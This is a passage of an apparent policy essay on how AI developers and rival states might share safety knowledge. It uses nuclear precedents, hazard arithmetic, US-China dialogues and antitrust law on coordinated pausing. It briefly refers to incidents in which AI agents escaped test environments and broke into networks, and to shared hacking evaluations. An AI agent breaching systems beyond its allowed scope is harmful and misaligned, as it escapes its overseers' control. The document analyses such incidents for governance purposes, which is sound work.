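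Stafford and Trager's main real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons could get help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Other factors, such as American promises to defend allies, also kept that number low. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that at least one historian doubts the treaty was a bargain of this kind. They also cite evidence that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek weapons, while joining the treaty makes it less likely to start a weapons programme. The help may therefore have caused some of the capability diffusion the treaty was supposed to prevent.

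Stafford and Trager assume that the leader's technology is completely safe for the laggard to use, because the leader has already tested it. That may not hold for AI. D might not get A's monitoring, staff or experience along with the technology, and it could lose control of a model that A had run safely. If D's use of the shared technology were hazardous enough, the bargain could raise the risk of an accident even though D had stopped its own research.

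A also can't bargain with discoveries that D can get for free. If D can download an open-weight model that is only four months behind the best, A's older discoveries may not be worth much to D. None of the safety-sharing agreements made since 2024 includes a request for an outsider to stop anything, so they can't produce this effect by themselves.

### Spillovers that counter leakage

The spread of safety techniques can reduce displacement even without a bargain. In Hoel's 1991 work on emissions, countries outside a climate agreement may cut less when its members cut more. *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers* (Golombek and Hoel, 2004) also considers the spread of technology. A country that commits to lower emissions has more reason to develop cleaner technology. Other countries can use some of that technology, which makes their own cuts cheaper, so they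 may reduce their emissions instead of raising them.

Safety research by A, B and C could do the same for D. Suppose that competition from the members leads D to raise its hazard by a fifth, from 0.40 to 0.48, as in one of the earlier displacement cases. If safety diffusion then cuts D's hazard by a quarter, that hazard falls to 0.36, lower than before the agreement. The total hazard is 0.75 and the probability of an accident is 52.8%, compared with 58.1% if D had sped up but learned nothing.

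This works only if D uses what it learns. Making a precaution cheaper doesn't help if D wouldn't take it even for free, and a developer whose customers can't judge safety may have little interest in taking it. The comparison with clean technology is also too favourable to methods like training on human feedback, which can make a model more capable as well as safer, whereas a soot filter doesn't increase a power station's output.

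### How much capability diffusion would cancel the gain

Safety diffusion alone lowered D's hazard from 0.40 to 0.30. Capability diffusion cancels that improvement if it raises D's hazard by one third, back to 0.40. In general, if safety diffusion removes a share s of D's hazard, a rise of s/(1 − s) in the remaining hazard cancels the improvement. That rise is 11% when s is one tenth and 100% when s is one half. So the more a repair reduces D's hazard, the more it can reveal about capability and still be worth sharing.

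D's hazard would have to rise much further to cancel the agreement's whole benefit, reaching 0.61, about twice the 0.30 that remained after safety diffusion. If it rises by half, as in the earlier table, the agreement still reduces the probability of an accident from 63.2% to 56.8%, although it would have reduced it more with no diffusion.

D may also respond to its new safety knowledge by speeding up, as the members did. If speeding up cancels 30% of its safety gain, its hazard before any capability diffusion is 0.33 instead of 0.30. The total hazard is then 0.72, the probability of an accident is 51.3%, and the break-even rise is only about 21%.

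The members' reactions could matter just as much. Suppose D learns both safety and capability, and A, B and C see it catching up and test less, so that each member's hazard rises from 0.13 to 0.15. The total rises from 0.84 to 0.90, and the probability of an accident rises to 59.3%. If the members instead decide that a lead they can't keep isn't worth hurrying for, and each member's hazard falls to 0.11, the total is 0.78, slightly lower than if D had learned nothing.

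Finally, the capability that reaches D might also reach E, a company that previously couldn't build anything dangerous. If E adds a hazard of 0.2 to the original 0.84, the total is 1.04 and the probability of an accident is 64.7%. That is higher than with no agreement, even though A, B and C are safer and D's hazard has risen only from 0.40 to 0.45.

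## Sharing safety knowledge with rivals

In the running example, the best outcome is for D to learn how A, B and C fixed their flaws without learning anything about how to build stronger models. Nuclear powers have tried to share safety knowledge in a similar way since the early 1960s, sometimes with rivals whose missiles were aimed at them.

### Locks for an enemy's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, first to weapons in Europe, where a thief or a rogue officer might have seized a weapon. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so the United States also shared the basic design with Moscow. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech.

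The United States gave other countries different amounts of help. After the Soviet Union broke up, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked closely together, and the United States paid for fences, alarms and stronger containers for moving warheads by rail. Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with locks in the 1990s, and the United States refused. Pakistan received training and security equipment after 2001, but no locks.

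In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which Bucknall and colleagues cite, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States shares such technology with some countries and withholds it from others. He attributes the difference mainly to the technology itself. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapon, but later locks were built deep into the warhead's electronics, so explaining how to make one would have meant discussing the warhead. Complicated technology also depends on practical know-how that engineers pass on by working together, which requires them to trust each other not to use the work to steal secrets. American and Russian scientists had built up some of that trust, partly through a joint experiment in 1988 on measuring each other's nuclear tests, while American and Chinese scientists had much less.

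Politics could explain much of the same pattern. Russia in the 1990s was poor and fairly friendly, while Washington increasingly suspected China of spying on US laboratories. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also limits what the United States can give Pakistan, which isn't one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises. With so few cases, it is hard to separate these explanations from Ding's. It is also unknown whether sharing the locks ever prevented an accident. The Soviet Union fitted similar devices to its own weapons, but it might have done so anyway.

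If Ding is right, some AI safety knowledge should be easy to share with a rival. The lesson of the Irregular breaches was to check that a test environment has no internet connection, and D could act on that after hearing one sentence. A method for training agents to stop when they meet a real target is more like a modern lock, because explaining it properly might require A to describe how it trains its agents in general.

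### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

In 1983 Soviet engineers noticed that inserting the control rods in one type of reactor could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it. Nobody fixed the fault in time, and in April 1986 it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

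Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall opened. WANO does roughly the same job worldwide as INPO does in the United States. This includes confidential reviews of members' plants, which were voluntary at first.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) reports that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by more than half between 1990 and the mid-2000s. But nearly every commercial operator belongs to WANO, so there are no outsiders to compare with members. Western governments also paid for improvements to Soviet-designed reactors in those years, and several countries closed their oldest ones. WANO probably helped, since it gave operators in Eastern Europe their first regular contact with Western plants, but how much it helped is unknown.

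The Fukushima disaster of 2011 shows a limit of such exchanges, which is that operators may not act on what they learn. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and knocked out some of its safety equipment. European operators strengthened their flood defences afterwards. James Acton and Mark Hibbs, in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), found that Japanese operators knew about the flood too, but Fukushima's owner, a WANO member, didn't make comparable improvements. After the disaster WANO decided to review every plant more often.

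WANO also had an easier task than an AI exchange between blocs would have. Its members, like INPO's, mostly didn't compete for customers, and they could report a faulty pump without revealing anything about nuclear weapons. A leading AI model is a commercial product that may also have military uses, so a report about how it failed can interest both competitors and intelligence agencies.

### Which kinds of AI safety work rivals could share

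Bucknall and colleagues look at four kinds of technical safety work that rival states might do together:

- protocols, which are written procedures and standards
- verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it
- infrastructure, such as shared computers and research software
- evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it does it

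For each, they consider whether cooperation could improve the world's best models, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm.

| | Protocols | Verification | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the best models | Very unlikely | Mostly unlikely | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Unlikely, except by giving developers a target |
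| Helps a rival catch up | Minimal risk | Avoidable if it checks only what both sides know | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Yes, if it shares ways to get the most out of a model |
| Reveals other secrets | Avoidable | Possible, such as chip designs or a data centre's security | Depends on what the sides build on | Yes for hacking, no for bias |
| Allows deliberate harm | Not directly | A hidden back door could fake compliance | Back doors, or misuse of the computers | Little from a list of questions, more from joint testing |

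"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that protocols and verification are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, but it does not argue that states should avoid the last two altogether.

A common definition of an "AI incident" is an example of a low-risk protocol. Officials from both countries would agree on which events count, how serious an event must be to require a report, and who should receive what information. They would mostly be writing down what both sides already know, so the definition wouldn't make anyone's model more capable. It would expose secrets only if someone insisted on needless detail. The main danger is that one side shapes the standard to suit its own companies, as states and firms have done in other industries.

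The reports are riskier to share than the definition. If OpenAI had told a rival state about the vulnerability behind the Hugging Face breach before anyone fixed it, that state could have exploited it. It would be safer to report the agents' behaviour at once and withhold the vulnerability until a fix was available.

A joint test of hacking ability is much harder to share. To find out the most a model can do, testers look for prompts and tools that improve its performance, and the same techniques can make a rival's model better at hacking. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and now appears in the standing instructions of some reasoning models. The test also gives developers a score to improve. A realistic version may need details of the networks that a country wants to protect. If rivals tested each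 other's models directly, each would also gain special access to the other's models.

Rivals could reduce these dangers by sharing the software that runs tests and keeping the hacking tasks private. They could also study the general science of testing together, such as how to tell whether a model has seen the questions before. Early signs suggest that a secure environment can let one side run a test without seeing the other's data. However, these options leave out some of the most useful knowledge, because a good method for running tests won't reveal a dangerous ability unless somebody also writes a good test for it.

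Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits to later work, so a low-risk area could turn out to be nearly useless. Suppose a shared definition of an incident lowers D's hazard from 0.40 to 0.38 and leaks nothing. With the members' total at 0.39, as before, the probability of an accident falls from 54.6% to 53.7%. Now suppose the members share a hacking test instead. D learns from it how to remove a quarter of its hazard, but also learns enough to raise the rest by a fifth, which leaves D at 0.36. The probability falls further, to 52.8%, despite the leak. A larger leak, like the earlier one that raised D's remaining hazard by half, would make an accident more likely than if nobody had shared anything. These figures are invented and leave out deliberate attacks, which a leaked hacking test could also make more likely.

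### What Chinese and Western researchers agree on

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about sharing. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The paper cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea that research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. It argues that sharing much of what is learned often benefits every party, with little or no competitive disadvantage.

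Some of the priorities in the consensus fit the low-risk areas well. It calls for shared reporting of serious hacking incidents that involve AI and clear red lines for models that undermine human control, and it describes misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern. But it also calls for harder tests of hacking ability, which Bucknall and colleagues would treat as much more sensitive. The two positions are compatible because the consensus lists research that somebody should do, doesn't require every country to see every result, and leaves governments to decide which parts are too sensitive to share.

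Bengio and colleagues also observe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If so, giving D a better method will sometimes achieve very little, because D isn't using the methods it already has. Bengio and colleagues call for stronger incentives and more accountability as well as more research.

### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

Chinese and American researchers already share a good deal. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most of the American papers have no foreign author. The two governments have cooperated less. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

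Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News*.

At the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly. The White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text used "AI" and "in November".

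On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He said the governments were still setting up the incident channel.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Keeping the promise would restrict how both sides use AI, but neither would learn from it how to make a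 model safer.

聯合新聞網 reported that the governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or what it produced. The public announcements include plans to share safety knowledge, but no example of one government giving the other a safety finding.

A working incident channel could still help. If A and D have the same flaw, a quick warning would give D less time to repeat A's accident. But the warning has to reach D's engineers with enough detail for them to find the flaw, and a message between governments might not reach them or include that detail.

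The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, when each promised to tell the other immediately about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. That agreement was meant mainly to prevent a misunderstanding. An AI channel could do the same if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network by mistake. But a channel doesn't oblige anyone to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

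### Proposals from Chinese institutions

The most detailed recent proposal is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), from a programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group made up mostly of Chinese companies and research institutes, with some foreign members, such as the British Standards Institution. The group assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

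The group proposes five kinds of joint work:

- safety evaluations whose results other countries can compare and review
- ways to check whether developers keep their safety commitments
- incident reporting, so that one platform's finding helps to protect others
- rules for agents and open-weight models that make it possible to trace who is responsible
- help for countries that lack testing tools and expertise

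The second and third proposals overlap with areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider easier, and the first overlaps with one of the harder ones. Comparable test results would be valuable, because CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models differed by six months. But governments could compare reliability results long before they trusted each other with hacking tests.

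The proposals are also evidence that Chinese institutions want more than general statements of principle. They go further than the safety commitments Chinese companies signed in 2024, which dealt with each company's own conduct. However, the group's conclusions don't represent any government's position. One contributing company is MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of copying Claude. Anthropic might hesitate to send MiniMax even a useful report about a flaw in Claude.

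### The case against sharing with rivals

Critics have a strong argument against sharing sensitive tests, because D could train its model on a hacking test that A had shared, which might make the model better at hacking without making it safer. Bessent, who helped to set up the AI dialogue, says that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Sharing tests that helped those models catch up would shrink that lead.

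The nuclear record supports this worry much more for complicated technology than for simple ideas. The idea of a lock seems to have given the Soviet Union no military advantage beyond better control of its own weapons. If the locks would have worked in Chinese or Pakistani weapons, refusing to help left everyone, including Americans, at slightly higher risk of an accidental or unauthorised explosion.

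Cooperation can also make a rival look safer than it is. Suppose D signs a joint safety standard but changes nothing, and its hazard stays at 0.40. The members relax because they believe D is now safer, so each one's hazard rises from 0.13 to 0.15 and the probability of an accident rises from 54.6% to 57.3%. Fukushima gives this objection some support, since outsiders could learn very little about the plant's flood defences from its WANO membership. An unwritten agreement such as the one Bessent described after Shenzhen is even weaker evidence of what a country will do.

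Real improvements can have a similar effect. A country that trusts its locks might keep more weapons assembled and ready to fire, which would cancel some of the added safety. This is the nuclear version of the speed offset and one reason to be cautious about helping a newer nuclear power secure its weapons.

The third worry is spying, which either side could do. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips may also learn how its owner guards it. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, dealt with this by allowing only approved sensors of limited resolution. The host could also inspect the plane beforehand or supply its own. The flights went on for years, but the United States accused Russia of misusing them and left the treaty in 2020. Russia left the next year.

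Suspicion can end cooperation even without proof that the cooperation leaked anything. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories stopped their exchanges in the late 1990s after allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs. Russia ended most of its nuclear security work with the United States in 2014, when relations collapsed over Ukraine. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but rivalry has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. In July 2026 experts from the two countries were still meeting at the centre unofficially. The AI dialogue could be more fragile because it takes place through the trade talks, so a quarrel over chips or minerals might suspend it.

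Developers can share simple repairs with rivals just by publishing them, as Anthropic did after the Irregular breaches. A private channel adds most when a finding is too dangerous to publish, such as a vulnerability that nobody has repaired yet. But a government that shares such a finding also gives its rival a possible weapon, so governments are likely to find the most useful warnings the hardest to share.

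## How membership rules, competition law and checking change the effect

A government can decide case by case whether to warn a rival, but companies in a sharing agreement usually settle this in advance. The agreement's terms cover who may join, whether findings stay inside the group, whether members also limit their speed, and whether an outsider checks what they do. Each term affects different parts of the change in total hazard.

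| Term | Members' hazard at unchanged speed | Speed offset | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Falls at more developers, unless members report less | Spreads to the new members | Fewer outsiders remain to react | Safety knowledge and capability both reach more developers |
| Published findings | Little change, unless members withhold more | Outsiders may speed up too | Little change | Mainly more safety diffusion |
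| A limit on speed | No direct change | Shrinks or disappears | Rises or falls, depending on how rivals respond | Little change |
| Outside checks | Falls further if members share more | Shrinks if checks correct false confidence | Shrinks if rivals believe the members' promises | Rises if evaluators carry secrets between companies |

### Who may join

If D joins A, B and C and benefits as they did, it halves its hazard and then loses 30% of that gain by speeding up, so its hazard falls from 0.40 to 0.26. The total hazard falls from 0.79 to 0.65, and the probability of an accident falls from 54.6% to 47.8%.

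But A may be less frank if D is in the group. If all four developers share so little that each gets only half the benefit, the total is 0.825 and the probability is 56.2%, slightly worse than when A, B and C shared freely among themselves. With these numbers, admitting D is worthwhile if the group loses less than 40% of the benefit of sharing.

Publishing the findings would help D without admitting it to the group, and would also help developers that nobody thought to invite. But a group that publishes everything can't punish a member that shares nothing by cutting it off, because that member can still read the reports.

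Yi and Shin (2000), in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, study firms that form research groups whose results partly leak to everyone else. They compare open membership, where any firm can join a group, with exclusive membership, where the existing members must agree. When a lot leaks, exclusive membership tends to produce larger groups than open membership.

The reason is free-riding. Firms in a large group take account of how their research helps one another, so they do more of it. Firms in a small group do less research but still benefit from whatever leaks out of the large group. Suppose six firms have split into a group of four and a group of two. Under open membership, one of the four can gain by moving to the smaller group, which leaves two groups of three. Under exclusive membership, the pair can turn that firm away, so the group of four stays together.

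This argument for exclusive groups is weaker when members keep their results private, since outsiders can't benefit from reports they never see. The model also puts each firm in only one group, but OpenAI and Anthropic each belong to five safety arrangements. A real developer that finds one group too demanding can join another without leaving the first.

### Complaints from those left out

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading laboratories of using safety to protect their position. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have a similar worry about relaxing competition law for the leaders, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Chinese state media objected to Amodei's call for a slower race. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily's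 complaint about a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

Amodei gave an answer in August 2026, though he was responding to Silicon Valley critics rather than Gomez. He said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies (Fortune, 2026). He thinks it is too simple to say that regulation always helps big companies or always restrains them, because so much depends on what the rules require.

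The same rule can burden competitors and reduce accident risk. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, report that the two companies lobbied for government rules that would also bind lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. A critic could call this raising rivals' costs, but in the running example it is also the most direct way to lower D's hazard.

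The complaint about incumbents is mainly about market power, and an agreement could increase the leaders' power while reducing accident risk. In Gan's model, laboratories race less hard when there are fewer of them, so driving out a small competitor might make an accident less likely, whatever the effect on prices. The complaint is relevant to safety when the excluded developer, D, stays in business. If the group keeps its fixes secret to look safer than D, D's customers keep using agents with flaws that A already knows how to fix.

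Cohere, Gomez's company, signed the Paris call, which remains open to new signatories, so it evidently doesn't object to every safety agreement. A group could answer much of the criticism by publishing its entry conditions, keeping the cost of joining low and releasing fixes to everyone after a short delay.

### Why sharing is easier to defend than slowing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, condemning them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

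Developers who share a report about a faulty test environment take nothing away from customers and may give them a safer product. Felstead expects most exchanges of this kind to survive a legal challenge. But competitors who agree to delay their next models are agreeing to restrict output, and a court might never consider whether the delay made anyone safer.

A safety argument might not protect an agreement among AI developers from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about AI safety agreements. One thought the ruling might prevent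 agencies and courts from balancing safety against lost competition.

Competition law also limits safety sharing. Companies that test one another's unreleased models may learn when a rival plans to launch and how good its product will be, which could make it easier for them to compete less. Such testing would probably prevent more accidents than the 2025 exercise on released models did, but it carries more legal risk.

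The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers some protection. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint design of safety tests. However, the act protects companies that are making or performing a contract, so loose cooperation among three laboratories might not qualify. It also excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise finds that the act only partly protects companies that want to slow down together.

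### Four ways to arrange a pause

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that developers stop work on a type of model when one of them finds a dangerous capability in it. They describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure. There is no agreement, so there is little for a court to condemn.
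- **A pausing contract.** The developers promise one another to stop if a model fails a test. This carries the greatest risk of automatic illegality.
- **A mutual auditor.** Each developer signs separately with the same outside tester and promises to pause when the tester reports a failure anywhere. One company's failure still stops another's work, but an independent tester with objective criteria would give the companies a plausible case for the rule of reason.
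- **A legal requirement.** Developers that pause because the law tells them to don't break competition law.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that gets close to building AGI first. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but helping the rival would presumably need the rival's consent. The two might then have an illegal agreement.

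Competition law therefore favours agreements that leave the speed offset in place. Companies can share what they know with fairly little legal risk and keep racing, but a promise not to use the added safety to go faster may need government backing. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

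Competition law can also discourage wide membership. Until December 2024, American guidelines presumed that a joint research project was lawful if at least three independent research efforts outside it could serve as close substitutes. That rule makes sense for protecting competition, but strong outsiders are also the developers best able to speed up when members hold back. A pacing agreement that left out three of them would therefore be more likely to shift risk to outsiders than one that included them.

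### Amodei, Lehane and the waiver

Amodei raised the legal problem in his September essay. He didn't think the government had to join talks among laboratories, but he wanted it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. Lehane said much the same three days later about OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

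Lehane and Amodei may have had different conversations in mind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes the three companies' talks as apparently about safety cooperation, not a wider agreement to slow or halt development. If so, Lehane is probably right that the talks need no waiver. But Amodei also wanted the industry to slow down, and discussing how much each company will slow is much harder to defend under competition law.

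Officials have mostly agreed with Lehane about the law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and compared them to "moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Lina Khan, his predecessor under President Biden, also saw no need for an AI exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same years, argued that companies don't need one for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these statements and finds that the officials are much more open to companies sharing information about threats and incidents than to a joint slowdown.

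Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said his team talked every day about how to support a strong American AI industry without permitting collusion. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that on 17 September Stanley Woodward, by then the head of the antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to extend its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to AI. He offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and said that none had asked for a meeting.

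Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, however, reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The accounts may differ because the companies went to an agency other than Woodward's, or asked after he spoke. A broad exemption is much more ambitious than Amodei's narrow waiver.

Under the existing guidance, which dates from 2014, companies that exchange technical signs of an attack, or ways to block one, are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The guidance distinguishes such information from prices, output and business plans. A version for AI could cover jailbreaks and incident reports in the same way. Most of the experts who answered the Chamber opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance and were still asking for it in mid-November. One suggested that the Justice Department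 could review a company's specific plan at its request.

Guidance describes only what the agencies intend to do. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue, although a judge may find the guidance persuasive. Only Congress could remove that risk. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill by mid-September.

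As described, the proposal would protect sharing and leave agreements on speed as risky as before.

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao are more hostile to the companies' request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the push for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks to use until Washington provides better leadership. Hanley and Rao agree with the laboratories that competitors should be able to talk about safety, but disagree about who should set the limits.

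### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, the day after Woodward spoke, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result.

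According to Fortune, the plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

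CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' core argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court told the engineers something very similar.

The plaintiffs' harder task may be proving that an agreement exists. Three executives who praise a competitor's essay haven't necessarily promised him or one another anything, and Felstead notes that courts don't treat competitors' unspoken coordination as an agreement under Section 1. Perfil reports that Amodei committed to slowing the development of frontier models, but a commitment by one company alone isn't an agreement either. A private message setting a joint schedule would change the case completely.

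SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its part of the dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself from the case, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The case was still a proposed class action at that point, and the ruling didn't decide whether anyone had broken the law.

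The suit challenges an alleged slowdown, not the exchange of incident reports, but it could still discourage sharing. A company lawyer who has to hand over every message sent to a competitor may advise engineers to send fewer, including messages that only describe a bug.

### Penalties for broken promises

*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models a race in which developers choose between safe and risky conduct and tend to copy whichever choice has paid better. When the danger is small, penalising all risky conduct can hold back development that would have benefited society.

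Han and colleagues propose letting each developer choose whether to pledge safe conduct, and penalising only those that break a pledge. Other developers or an institution can impose the penalties. This leads to good outcomes for society in every short-race scenario they consider. Developers that want to be safe can find each other without relying on unenforced promises, and the rule doesn't force every developer to be cautious when caution brings little benefit.

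To deter a developer from hiding an incident, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed what the developer gains by hiding it. Suppose hiding an incident would save a developer $2 million in legal costs and embarrassment. If the other members have a 10% chance of finding out, the penalty must be more than $20 million. If they have a 50% chance, it must be more than $4 million. Better checking can therefore make much smaller penalties sufficient.

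Existing groups have few penalties. The obvious one is expulsion, but expelling B would make it more dangerous. If B loses access to the others' repairs and its hazard returns from 0.13 to 0.20, the total hazard rises from 0.79 to 0.86 and the probability of an accident from 54.6% to 57.7%. A fine, or a higher insurance premium like the one a badly run nuclear plant pays, would punish B while letting it keep access to the repairs. Penalties for failing to report are also legally safer than penalties for exceeding a speed limit, because a group that fines members for working too fast closely resembles a cartel.

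### Trust between two rivals

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* opens with this exchange and models why two firms that both want to stop might keep going.

Advancing for another month raises a firm's future profits by some percentage and exposes both firms to some risk of ruin. In the model, the danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. If a firm's rival has stopped for good, the firm should stop as soon as the monthly risk reaches the percentage gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month of progress adds 2% to future profits and the monthly risk starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. The firm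 should then stop after 20 months.

If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past that point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. This also depends on each firm knowing that the other is rational.

The logic weakens when a firm learns late that a rival has stopped. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1% a month and D would stop as soon as it learned that A had stopped. The chance of a disaster before D hears is about 5.7% if the news takes six months on average, and about 1% if it takes one month. (These figures aren't in the paper, but they follow from its model, which assumes that the delay is random with a constant rate.) If news travels slowly enough, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If it travels quickly, the firms always stop eventually, though each would prefer another to stop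 first.

The paper then adds the possibility that a rival is reckless and will never stop. What happens depends on how much the firms trust each other:

- With low trust, they always race until disaster strikes.
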